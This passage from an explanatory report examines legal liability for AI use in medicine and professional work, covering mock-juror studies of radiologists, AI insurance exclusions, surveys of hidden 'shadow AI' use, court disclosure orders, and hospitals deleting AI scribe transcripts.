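Contracts can move the cost again. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1,000,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 50% to the vendor, in a state where each pays its own share. The vendor owes $500,000. But if the hospital agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from clinical use, it has to reimburse the $500,000, raising its total from $200,000 to $700,000. If the vendor had instead agreed to indemnify the hospital, the vendor could end up paying the hospital's share. The doctor has probably never seen the contract. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*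 (2026) complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

A stored AI output matters more when several parties might be at fault. It may show that the software missed a tumor, which helps the doctor's case against the vendor, or that the software found the tumor and the doctor overruled the software.

### What mock jurors do with an AI finding

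Since real verdicts are scarce, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

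In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed. Half did when the AI had also missed it, but the difference from 56% could be due to chance. That share fell to a third when participants were also told the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

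*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how people judge liability. Its 282 participants read about the same kind of missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with it, and missed the bleed both times. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) given the two-reading version.

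| Brain-bleed case | Share siding with the patient | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% | Brown University |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% | Brown University |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its false omission rate | about 33% | Brown University |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% | Brown University |
| AI found it; radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% | Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* |
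| AI found it; radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% | Penn State |

The gap between one reading and two is large, given that the second reading did not help the patient. The researchers did not test why. Participants may have seen the second reading as a sign of effort, or thought that a radiologist who reached an opinion before seeing the AI's was entitled to keep it. Reading twice also takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that practices will probably have to weigh that time against lower liability.

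In all of these experiments, participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of losing an actual trial. The differences between versions of a description are more informative because which version each participant read was random.

### When the AI recommends a treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on following an AI's treatment advice. The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults and analyzed answers from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation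 or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

Participants did not choose a winner, so the study has no share siding with the patient. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The averages were:

- 5.77 when the doctor accepted advice to give the standard dose
- 5.09 when the doctor accepted advice to give the large dose
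- 4.55 when the doctor rejected advice to give the large dose
- 3.87 when the doctor rejected advice to give the standard dose

Participants therefore judged the same treatment more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. They rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.77 when the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 when it had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for the large dose was the same. Giving the standard dose instead of the large one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, but these participants judged doctors somewhat more favorably for following it.

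Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans recruited in 2023. The order of the four ratings was the same, but the AI's support now raised a decision's rating by only about 0.4 points. The samples differ, so it isn't certain that attitudes changed. If they did, a doctor deciding today whether to overrule an AI system also has to guess what jurors will think of AI several years from now. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice (6.03) than to reject it (5.31).

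### Whether to keep the AI's findings

These results suggest that a stored AI finding could be used against a radiologist who wrongly overruled it, and might help defend one who agreed with it. A hospital deciding whether to keep all its AI findings doesn't know in advance whether they will help or hurt in a lawsuit, but it can make a rough estimate from the brain case.

Suppose patients sue the hospital over abnormalities that its radiologists missed, and the mock jurors' percentages are the hospital's chance of losing. That chance is 56% if AI isn't mentioned, 75% if the stored findings show that the AI caught the abnormality, and 50% if they show that it didn't. If the AI caught a fraction f of these abnormalities, the average chance of losing with stored findings is 50% + 25% × f, which is higher than 56% when f is above 0.24. An AI system that caught less than a quarter of what radiologists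 miss would not be much use, so storing a good system's findings would, on average, raise the hospital's chance of losing.

If jurors learn how often the AI is wrong, the break-even point rises to about 55%, based on the 33% figure for cases where the AI also missed the abnormality. It would rise further if error rates also made jurors more forgiving of radiologists who overruled a correct finding. But to calculate error rates for its own patients, a hospital has to keep enough AI findings to compare with what later turned out to be true. If it deletes the damaging findings, it also loses data it needs to show how often the AI is wrong.

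A second reading likewise helps the radiologist only if someone can prove that the first reading happened before the AI's result appeared. Participants in the experiment simply read that there had been two readings, but in practice the most convincing proof is a time-stamped entry that the radiologist could not change afterward. A hospital that hopes to benefit from double reading therefore has a reason to keep more records, including a record of the radiologist missing the same bleed twice.

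The estimate may understate the case for keeping AI findings, because jurors in the version without AI didn't know that an AI finding might exist. In a real case, the patient's lawyer can ask whether the radiologist used AI, and a hospital that says it did but deleted the result may do worse than 56%. Some hospitals can't delete AI findings because they store them permanently with the images.

Fear of the record may also change patient care. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, since a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then have additional scans and worry because of the radiologist's caution. The hospital's records would show radiologists and AI agreeing nearly all the time, and a reviewer could easily take this as a sign that the AI was accurate.

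### What insurers will cover

Insurance normally turns an uncertain loss into a known premium, but since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies. The wording comes from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, has written a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

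Insurers could cover a large but predictable risk by charging high premiums. Refusing to cover AI use suggests that they don't trust their estimates of the risk, or that they fear many claims at once. Both concerns would be reasonable, because insurers have few past claims to learn from, and selling more policies would not spread the risk of a fault in one widely used model, which could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same month.

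The exclusions are weaker evidence than they might seem, though. They are optional, so we can't infer from their existence how many policies contain them. An insurer may also remove AI from a general policy to sell separate cover for it. General liability insurance mainly covers incidents like a visitor's fall in the lobby, while doctors and lawyers have separate malpractice policies, which may treat AI differently.

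For a professional whose insurance policy excludes AI, part of the uncertainty is what counts as using it. Suppose a consultant writes a report with a chatbot's help, a client loses $400,000 by relying on the report, and nobody can tell whether the consultant or the chatbot made the mistake. If the policy excludes any claim involving AI, the insurer could use saved prompts to deny the entire $400,000 claim. Without those prompts, the insurer might never learn that the consultant used a chatbot. The consultant would then have a reason to hide the AI use even if the law were clear about who was responsible for the report.

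## Do people hide AI use or turn to unapproved tools because they fear liability?

A consultant whose insurance excludes AI has a legal reason to hide using a chatbot, but may hide it for other reasons. Employees were using unapproved software long before chatbots existed, a practice known as shadow IT, and researchers have studied why for years.

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic works on the subject. They group the causes roughly into what makes shadow IT possible (enablers), what makes people want it (motivators) and missing barriers. An earlier study they cite found that 80% of employees used software their IT department had not approved. Raković, Sakal and colleagues, in *Shadow IT*, describe it as mostly a way to handle non-routine problems that the official system has no function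 for. For example, a ward manager might keep a private spreadsheet of borrowed equipment because the hospital's software can't track it.

In this scheme, fear of liability fits best as a barrier. A doctor who puts patient data into an unapproved app may break privacy rules, and can't later claim to have followed the hospital's procedure. Medico-legal advice in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, warns that using AI decision tools outside their approved scope may increase personal liability. A doctor who fears being sued therefore has good reason to use the approved tool, or no AI at all.

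Fear of liability could still lead to shadow AI in two ways. Doctors might use personal accounts to keep records away from the hospital. Doctors might also turn to unapproved tools because their employer is afraid. If a hospital's lawyers block every AI scribe because they can't tell who would be liable for errors, a tired doctor may paste notes into ChatGPT to get home sooner. The doctor would give speed as the reason, even though legal uncertainty led to the ban.

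There is little good evidence on the effects of bans. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. A ban like this leaves staff with the same work but no approved AI tools. In April 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals at large companies for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% of respondents who had used AI at work had done so while believing that company policy did not allow it. Rules clearly fail to stop many people, but we can't tell from this figure how many more would have used AI without them.

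*Leaving the Shadow*, a study of 27 shadow systems based on 35 interviews, found that after discovering such systems, organizations phased some out, replaced others, and kept some under the official control of either the IT department or the business unit. Bringing these systems into the open matters for oversight because, as Klotz and colleagues point out, some methods of governing openly run systems do not work on hidden ones.

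### What family doctors worry about

The most useful survey on liability comes from British family doctors, known as GPs. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added questions about AI to the 2025 survey of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), and 2,108 practicing GPs answered them. According to the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 13% used AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. More than half of the doctors who used AI were therefore using at least one tool of their own. The survey also asked about concerns:

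| Share of GPs concerned about | Don't use AI | Use practice's tools | Use own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional liability and medico-legal issues | 89% | 80% | 80% |
| Lack of regulatory oversight | 88% | 78% | 74% |
| Clinical errors | 83% | 69% | 70% |
| Patient privacy and data security | 82% | 69% | 69% |

Doctors who used their own tools were as worried about liability as those who used their practice's. If fear of liability were pushing doctors toward unapproved tools, we would expect the first group to be more worried. The two groups had only about 230 and 270 doctors, so the true difference could be as much as about seven percentage points in either direction, but a large difference is unlikely.

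Doctors who did not use AI were more worried about liability than those who did, so the worry does seem to go with staying away from AI. They were also more worried about the three other concerns, including privacy. The gap was nine percentage points for liability and 13 for privacy, but large gaps are harder to get when nearly everyone is worried, so comparing odds is fairer. The odds that a non-user was worried were between 2 and 2.6 times the odds for a user on all four concerns, with liability at the bottom of that range.

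RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites these percentages when it calls liability and medico-legal risk the most significant barriers to adoption. The percentages show that liability is the most common worry, but not that it is the most significant barrier, since four in five of the doctors using AI shared that worry.

The survey also can't show cause and effect, because it questioned each doctor only once. Worry may keep doctors away from AI, but using AI for a few months may also make them worry less. Or some doctors may be naturally cautious, and so both worry more and adopt new tools later. The similar levels of worry in the two groups of users could be misleading too. Among GPs under 35, 15% used only tools they had obtained themselves, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or more. If younger doctors worry less about being sued, they would lower the average level of worry among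 own-tool users and could hide a real effect of fear.

"Professional liability and medico-legal issues" is also a broad category that could mean anything from a patient's lawsuit to a regulatory complaint, so the 89% is very weak evidence about uncertainty itself. The interview study *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports specifically that uncertainty about how legal and professional consequences apply may discourage professionals from adopting AI, and one interviewee described using it as being "at your own peril". This finding also concerns avoiding AI rather than hiding its use.

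New guidance that applies only to England may allow a better test. RCGP's list of guidance includes a September 2026 document on AI liability and the coverage of state indemnity schemes, published by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. In 2025, 31% of GPs in England used AI, compared with 20% in Scotland. If RCGP repeats its questions, researchers could see whether worry and GPs' use of their own tools fell further in England than in Scotland. It would be hard to attribute any difference to the liability guidance, though, because England also issued new guidance on AI scribes in September and a register of suppliers in October.

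Much of this self-obtained AI use may not have broken any rule. Pulse's *AI adoption in UK general practice 'unsupervised and fragmented', finds study* reports another survey, of more than 1,000 UK GPs, in which 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. Most of these doctors' employers seem to have made no decision either way. Charlotte Blease, one of the researchers, said in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) that doctors use these systems "because they help — not because anyone told them to".

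### The reasons workers give

American healthcare workers give similar reasons for using tools their employer has not approved. In December 2025 the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer commissioned an online survey of 518 of them, about half clinicians and half administrators. Its report *Shadow AI* says that 40% had come across an unapproved AI tool at work without using it, and that 17% had used one. Almost half of those users cited a faster workflow, and a third said they had no approved tool or that the approved ones lacked a function they wanted. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the clinicians who had used such tools and 10% of the administrators who had. One in ten said they had used an unapproved tool in direct patient care (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

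The reported reasons don't include fear of liability. Wolters Kluwer's list of eight AI risks doesn't include it either, though it does include regulatory compliance. People can't pick an answer that isn't on the list, so the missing answer is poor evidence that they don't think about lawsuits. The sample is also small, since 17% of 518 is about 88 people.

PagerDuty's survey has the same gap. Among people who used AI for work, 33% said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% because of restrictive policies or fear of what their peers would think. Twenty-nine percent were unsure whether their use was allowed, and the same share said they would not hide it. PagerDuty also asked whether people would disclose their AI use or stay quiet to avoid being told it wasn't allowed, and 39% preferred to tell no one. Because the question gave only one reason for staying quiet, someone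 who did so out of embarrassment, or because a client might sue, would have to choose the same answer.

A survey of 1,000 adults for Laserfiche, which sells document management software, comes slightly closer to the question. It found that nearly half of American employees were hiding AI-assisted work from their bosses. They worried that others would see it as lazy (16%), out of step with company policy (16%) or risky (15%). "Risky" could mean a lawsuit, leaked data or a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Even if everyone who chose it was thinking of a lawsuit, that fear would be no more common than the fear of looking lazy.

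Few of these sponsors are neutral. Wolters Kluwer's report ends by recommending the company's own AI product for clinicians, and PagerDuty advises executives to move workers onto "proven platforms". If workers say they want faster approved tools, these companies have something to sell, but they would have much less to offer if workers said they feared malpractice suits. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it probably influences which answers the surveys offer. The GP research also has interested backers. Optum UK, a health services company, helped pay for the focus groups and the report, and the RCGP speaks for doctors who would like someone to settle the liability question.

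The largest study of concealment, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is less tied to a product. The University of Melbourne ran it with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, and it covered 48,000 people. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that, of the employees who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 44% admitted breaking their organization's policies. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% worldwide and 51% in Australia were not open about their AI use.

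A study of 47 countries could be used to look for an effect of the law. New Zealand would be an especially interesting case, because a public scheme there compensates people for injuries and mostly bars them from suing. If New Zealand's hospital staff hid AI about as often as Australia's, fear of being sued would be an unlikely explanation. (Fear of discipline would remain possible, since New Zealand's doctors can still lose their licenses.)

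There is more evidence that people are uncertain about their employer's rules. In PagerDuty's survey, 86% believed their company had a formal AI policy, but 81% thought the company applied its rules differently to leaders. A fifth of the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey did not agree that their organization communicated its AI policies clearly, compared with 11% of administrators. Some workers would apparently welcome stricter rules if they were clear. In a survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, 70% said stricter AI policies would reassure them, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

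### When a judge asks

Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, so lawyers who use it in those courts must either tell the judge or conceal it. The first orders came within two weeks of a May 2023 *New York Times* report about a lawyer who had relied on cases invented by ChatGPT. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces several of these orders.

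The orders differ in what they require. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas told lawyers to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. A lawyer could sign this without revealing whether AI had been used. Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required lawyers to name the tool and say how they used it, which would give a reviewer much more information. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose whether they had used AI "in any way", and his order was not limited to generative AI.

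Grossman and Brown are computer science professors, and Grimm is a retired federal judge. They object that the orders duplicate Rule 11 of the federal rules, which already makes lawyers responsible for the filings they sign. A lawyer who isn't deterred by Rule 11 is unlikely to be deterred by another certificate. The orders also don't make clear whether lawyers have to report correcting a brief with Grammarly or searching a legal database that has AI features. Detailed disclosure might also reveal strategy that the work-product rule protects. Grossman and colleagues expect the orders to discourage legitimate uses of AI that could save clients money and help people who can't afford a lawyer.

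This prediction is about uncertainty over what to disclose, not over who is liable for a harm. A lawyer unsure whether an order covers Grammarly could stop using it, disclose it just in case, or keep using it and say nothing. The last response would hurt oversight. Grossman and colleagues don't measure how lawyers respond. They would accept a court-wide rule adopted after public comment, and they see no problem with requiring people who represent themselves to disclose AI help.

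*Mandatory AI Disclosures*, an article in favor of disclosure, criticizes the fragmented rules and calls for one federal standard. So people on both sides of the disclosure debate think the patchwork is a problem. It persists at least in New York, where judges set their own requirements without a statewide rule, according to National Law Review.

Evidence on whether lawyers comply is very weak. The Maryland Appellate Blog's *The AI Apocalypse Has Likely Already Hit Maryland's Appellate Courts* (2024) said that no member of the Florida Bar had yet affirmatively disclosed using AI. That was more than two years ago, and we can't treat the zero as a rate of concealment because we don't know how many Florida lawyers had used AI in a filing or had any duty to disclose it.

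Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing cases before judges who order lawyers to disclose AI use with cases before judges who don't. If invented citations were equally common in both groups, and hardly any lawyers under an order had disclosed AI use, the orders would have failed to make lawyers either more careful or more open. If invented citations were rarer under the orders but disclosures were rare too, lawyers might be avoiding AI, checking its output better or hiding their use better, since sanctions for invented citations give them a reason to do all three.

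### The social price of admitting it

A client or manager who disapproves of AI can harm a worker without taking legal action. Freelancers depend on reviews and platform scores to get their next job, and *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that this gives them a particular reason to conceal AI use. In interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers described hiding signs of AI use to avoid stigma and negative judgments. One data analyst had assumed that only he and his colleagues used AI, since they were fairly junior, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too.

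*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested whether workers are right to expect disapproval for it. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Compared with the dashboard group, those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool. In a second experiment, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague or no help.

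The researchers then asked 1,718 people to choose between job candidates and paid them according to how well the chosen candidate performed. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose candidates who used it every day. In a final experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that suited AI. All the participants were judging strangers online, so an employee with a long record of hard work might get more sympathy.

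Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure. Saying that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only proofread it, did not prevent the drop. Schilke and Reimann's paper, *The transparency dilemma*, found a penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so people who disclose AI use might still be trusted less even if a rule required everyone to do so.

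People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. A designer deciding whether to disclose therefore has to estimate the chance of getting caught. If disclosure reduces a client's trust by 20% and exposure reduces it by 30% (an invented figure), hiding AI use preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Few clients can detect AI use that reliably, so stigma alone could explain a lot of concealment.

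These experiments mostly measure what people think of AI users. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, instead measured how workers behave when an evaluator can see their AI use. He hired 450 American freelancers at $10 each to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. All knew that an HR specialist would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see only how accurate some workers had been, but for others would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

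Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when this was private but 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less often even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong track record did not help.

Their fear turned out to be reasonable. Almog rehired some of the workers and asked them to rate one another. They penalized taking the AI's advice three more times slightly more than giving one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on picking accurate partners.

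Nobody in this experiment could plausibly have been sued over a mislabeled image. The workers also had no way to hide their reliance on AI, so they relied on it less. An employer who logs every AI interaction might get accurate logs but lead employees to use AI too little. Doctors may be under similar pressure. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A GP who keeps quiet about using ChatGPT may be worried about the opinions of other partners in the practice rather than a lawsuit.

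Stigma may fade as more people use AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. The engineers rated its author as 9% less competent when they believed that AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Only 41% of the reviewers had adopted AI, and those who had showed almost no bias. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no penalty among developers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, and ruled out one as large as in the 2025 study. But Schilke and Reimann still saw trust fall among people who used AI often.

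The developers felt comfortable telling managers and colleagues about AI, which is consistent with either stigma or legal fear being the reason people hide it. Developers have no license to lose and are rarely sued personally over a bug, so they would have little legal reason to hide AI use. A profession with both heavy AI use and strict licensing would be more informative. If its members still hid AI use after their colleagues had stopped minding, legal fear would be a better explanation than stigma.

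It is easier to find the opposite case, where people have little to fear from tort law but using AI is still slightly embarrassing. Almog cites Ling and colleagues, who found that people under-reported their AI use in a university survey to give a more acceptable answer. Using a chatbot for coursework is unlikely to injure anyone, and little depended on the survey. Some respondents may have worried about rules on cheating, but this is again fear of an institution's discipline rather than of a court.

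### Fear of the employer and fear of the court

Workers have more immediate reasons to fear their employer than a court, because using ChatGPT at work is much more likely to lead to a reprimand than a lawsuit. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of the employees who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If 66% of AI users broke the rules, almost a third of all AI users in these companies had faced such consequences (66% × 48% = 32%). That seems high compared with a survey of 3,750 executives and employees by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, reports that 78% of the executives in that survey wanted to discipline shadow AI use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy. The surveys cover different people, and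 the true share may lie between their figures.

Fear of legal liability probably explains only a small part of the hidden AI use among ordinary office workers, who mostly worry about managers, colleagues and company rules. It is less clear whether this is true of doctors and lawyers, because most surveys on hiding AI use do not separate licensed professionals from other workers. The GP survey links worry about liability to not using AI, and it gives no sign that worried doctors prefer unapproved tools. But the GPs were not asked whether they told their patients or partners about using AI, so the survey cannot show whether fear led some of them to hide it.

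To separate these fears, researchers would have to list them as separate survey answers: my employer might discipline me, a patient might sue me, the regulator might investigate me, I don't know who would be responsible, people would think less of me. They could also tell a random half of the doctors that the state would cover any claim over an AI error, then ask all of them whether they would mention the AI to a colleague. If both halves answered the same way, fear of paying damages would not explain their silence.

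That still leaves the hospital whose lawyers ban AI and whose doctors then use it privately. The GP data offer a little evidence against this being common. Doctors in poorer areas were less likely to have AI from their practice, and if they had simply replaced it with their own tools, their total use would have been about the same as elsewhere. It was 27%, compared with 35% in richer areas. Some of them may have turned to ChatGPT, but many seem to have gone without AI. (A missing tool is not the same as a forbidden one, and a ban might provoke more defiance.)

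Employers also respond to the same law in opposite ways. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said that some of England's regional health boards forbid all AI use while others encourage doctors to try it. The boards are subject to the same courts and medical regulator, so liability law can't fully explain the bans. Unclear law may still contribute, because it lets both cautious and enthusiastic boards believe their policies are responsible. If the boards' policies became more alike after the September 2026 guidance on liability, that would suggest legal uncertainty had caused some of the bans, along with any private AI use they led to.

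## Do hospitals and police delete AI drafts and transcripts to avoid lawsuits?

Even a hospital that is open about using an AI scribe has to decide what to do with the recordings and transcripts. Police departments face a similar choice when they use AI to draft reports from body-camera audio. In both fields, people who advise on these records or design the software have said fairly openly that they would rather not have the records when lawyers ask for them.

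### From the recording to the signed note

An AI scribe's work goes through several versions, and a reviewer can check each one only against an earlier one. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* describes the steps for a product made by Abridge. Clinicians recorded visits on their phones, which sent the audio to cloud servers. Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio, a language model wrote a note from the transcript, and the clinician edited the note.

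Suppose a patient says she takes fifteen milligrams of a drug and the software transcribes it as "fifty". The transcript and the draft will both have the wrong dose, so a reviewer needs the audio to find the mistake. If the language model makes the error when it writes the note, the transcript is enough. A doctor told California legislators that an AI had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). A transcript would show that the patient meant pine needles, but with only the note, a reader would think the patient had admitted to drug use.

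Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the doctor changed. If the doctors in a clinic sign 95% of their drafts without changing a word, either the AI scribe is excellent or the doctors aren't reading the drafts. A reviewer would need the transcripts to find out which.

Doctors sometimes need the earlier versions too. In interviews with 17 Toronto-area family doctors for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, one doctor described finding statements in a draft and not knowing whether the patient had made them or the scribe had invented them. The doctor guessed that the odds were 50/50. Even the audio misses things, such as a patient pointing to where it hurts. Another doctor's note covered weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure but left out the patient's metastatic cancer, because both of them knew about it and nobody had mentioned it aloud.

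When records of real visits are missing, researchers can stage visits instead. HealthDay (2026) reports that notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than human notes on five standardized cases from the Veterans Health Administration. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers had recordings of all five simulated visits, some of which included accented speech, background noise or masks. A hospital could repeat such a test, but it would learn more from real transcripts about how the scribe performs with its own doctors and patients.

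Good Morning America reports that Kaiser Permanente, which provides AI scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians and pharmacists, has found invented content to be "quite rare". Even a low rate could affect many patients. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Kaiser's physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. If one note in 1,000 contained invented content, at least 2,500 notes would be affected.

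### How long hospitals keep the transcripts

According to IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan suspected that most, and perhaps all, American institutions delete their scribe transcripts once the doctor has finalized the note, mainly because of malpractice liability. Many hospitals never receive the audio.

"Perhaps all" is a strong claim to base on professional conversations, and Goodman and Morgan themselves suggest anonymous surveys so hospitals can find out what others do. Unlike immediate deletion, UCLA Health's 14-day schedule at least gives a quality team time to look at the transcripts.

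Vendors also have no common standard for retaining audio, transcripts and notes, according to a comparison by Sara Gerke and a coauthor, Simon, that Misrai and colleagues describe. Some vendors remove patients' identities from transcripts and recordings and keep them to build future products. The hospital may then have nothing to check the scribe's notes against, even though the vendor still has the transcripts and recordings.

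At least one malpractice insurer recommends deleting recordings. Byrne (2025), in *Always On*, an article for ProAssurance, tells physicians that a complete recording "will undoubtedly be discoverable" and that there is "scant justification" for keeping it once an accurate note is in the chart. The worst case, according to Byrne, is a recording that doesn't match the note. Even a minor mismatch could make the whole medical record look unreliable, or suggest that the doctor signed the note without reading it properly. Byrne recommends that practices set a clear retention policy and follow it consistently, which should also protect them from accusations of spoliation (improperly destroying evidence).

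Some mismatches are deliberate and harmless. One of the Toronto doctors told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, but wrote in the note that it was a large, fixed and concerning mass. The doctor was trying not to frighten the patient, but a lawyer with both the transcript and the note could ask why the patient heard only the milder version.

### When a transcript would help the doctor

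A transcript can also win a case for the doctor. Suppose a patient has a stroke after stopping a blood thinner and says nobody warned her of the danger. If the transcript shows that she was warned, she will probably drop the claim. Goodman and Morgan point out that patients increasingly make their own recordings, so a hospital that has deleted its transcript may have no record of its own to compare with the patient's version.

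Hospital lawyers could accept all this and still prefer deletion, because the signed note is already evidence for the doctor. A transcript that agrees with the note helps the defense a little, but one that contradicts it can hurt the defense a lot. Suppose a hospital loses 30% of claims when it has only the note, 25% when a transcript supports the note and 60% when a transcript contradicts it. Keeping transcripts then helps only if fewer than one in seven contradict the note. (At one in seven, the average is 6/7 × 25% + 1/7 × 60% = 30%.) Contradictions may be rarer than that across all visits, but they are probably more common among visits that lead to lawsuits.

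These figures are invented, and AI could change them. If jurors suspect that doctors sign AI notes without reading them, those notes will be weaker evidence on their own and a supporting transcript will be worth more. Misrai and colleagues caution that a transcript's value in a dispute depends on its accuracy, and speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with some accents and languages.

A hospital that fears lawsuits could still check some transcripts before deleting them, so that fear doesn't explain deleting them all unchecked. Misrai and colleagues favor a short retention period, which could last until the doctor has validated the transcript or for a fixed time in which a quality team can take samples. For example, a hospital with 100,000 visits a year could pick 200 at random, compare each note with its recording and then delete the recordings. If eight notes had a serious error,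 the hospital could estimate an error rate of 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 8%. If ten of that year's patients later sued, there would be only about a 2% chance that the sample included any of their visits.

This doesn't remove all the legal risk, because the 4% figure might itself interest a patient's lawyer. It also can't replace a long-term archive. For example, Goodman and Morgan want to know whether patients with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis, and researchers can't study that with transcripts kept for only two weeks.

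### A patient asks for the recording

In August 2026 a Washington State trial court decided *Raphael v. Mantei*, one of the first American cases about scribe recordings. Henry describes the case in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written for the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the clinic.

At the end of a telehealth visit, a physician at The Vancouver Clinic told Gail Renee Raphael that she was withdrawing as her doctor. The clinic's scribe had recorded the visit, and Raphael asked the court for the recording. Washington law entitles patients to their recorded health information, except information that is "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The judge ruled that helping a physician write up a visit is an administrative purpose, so the clinic did not have to hand over the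 recording.

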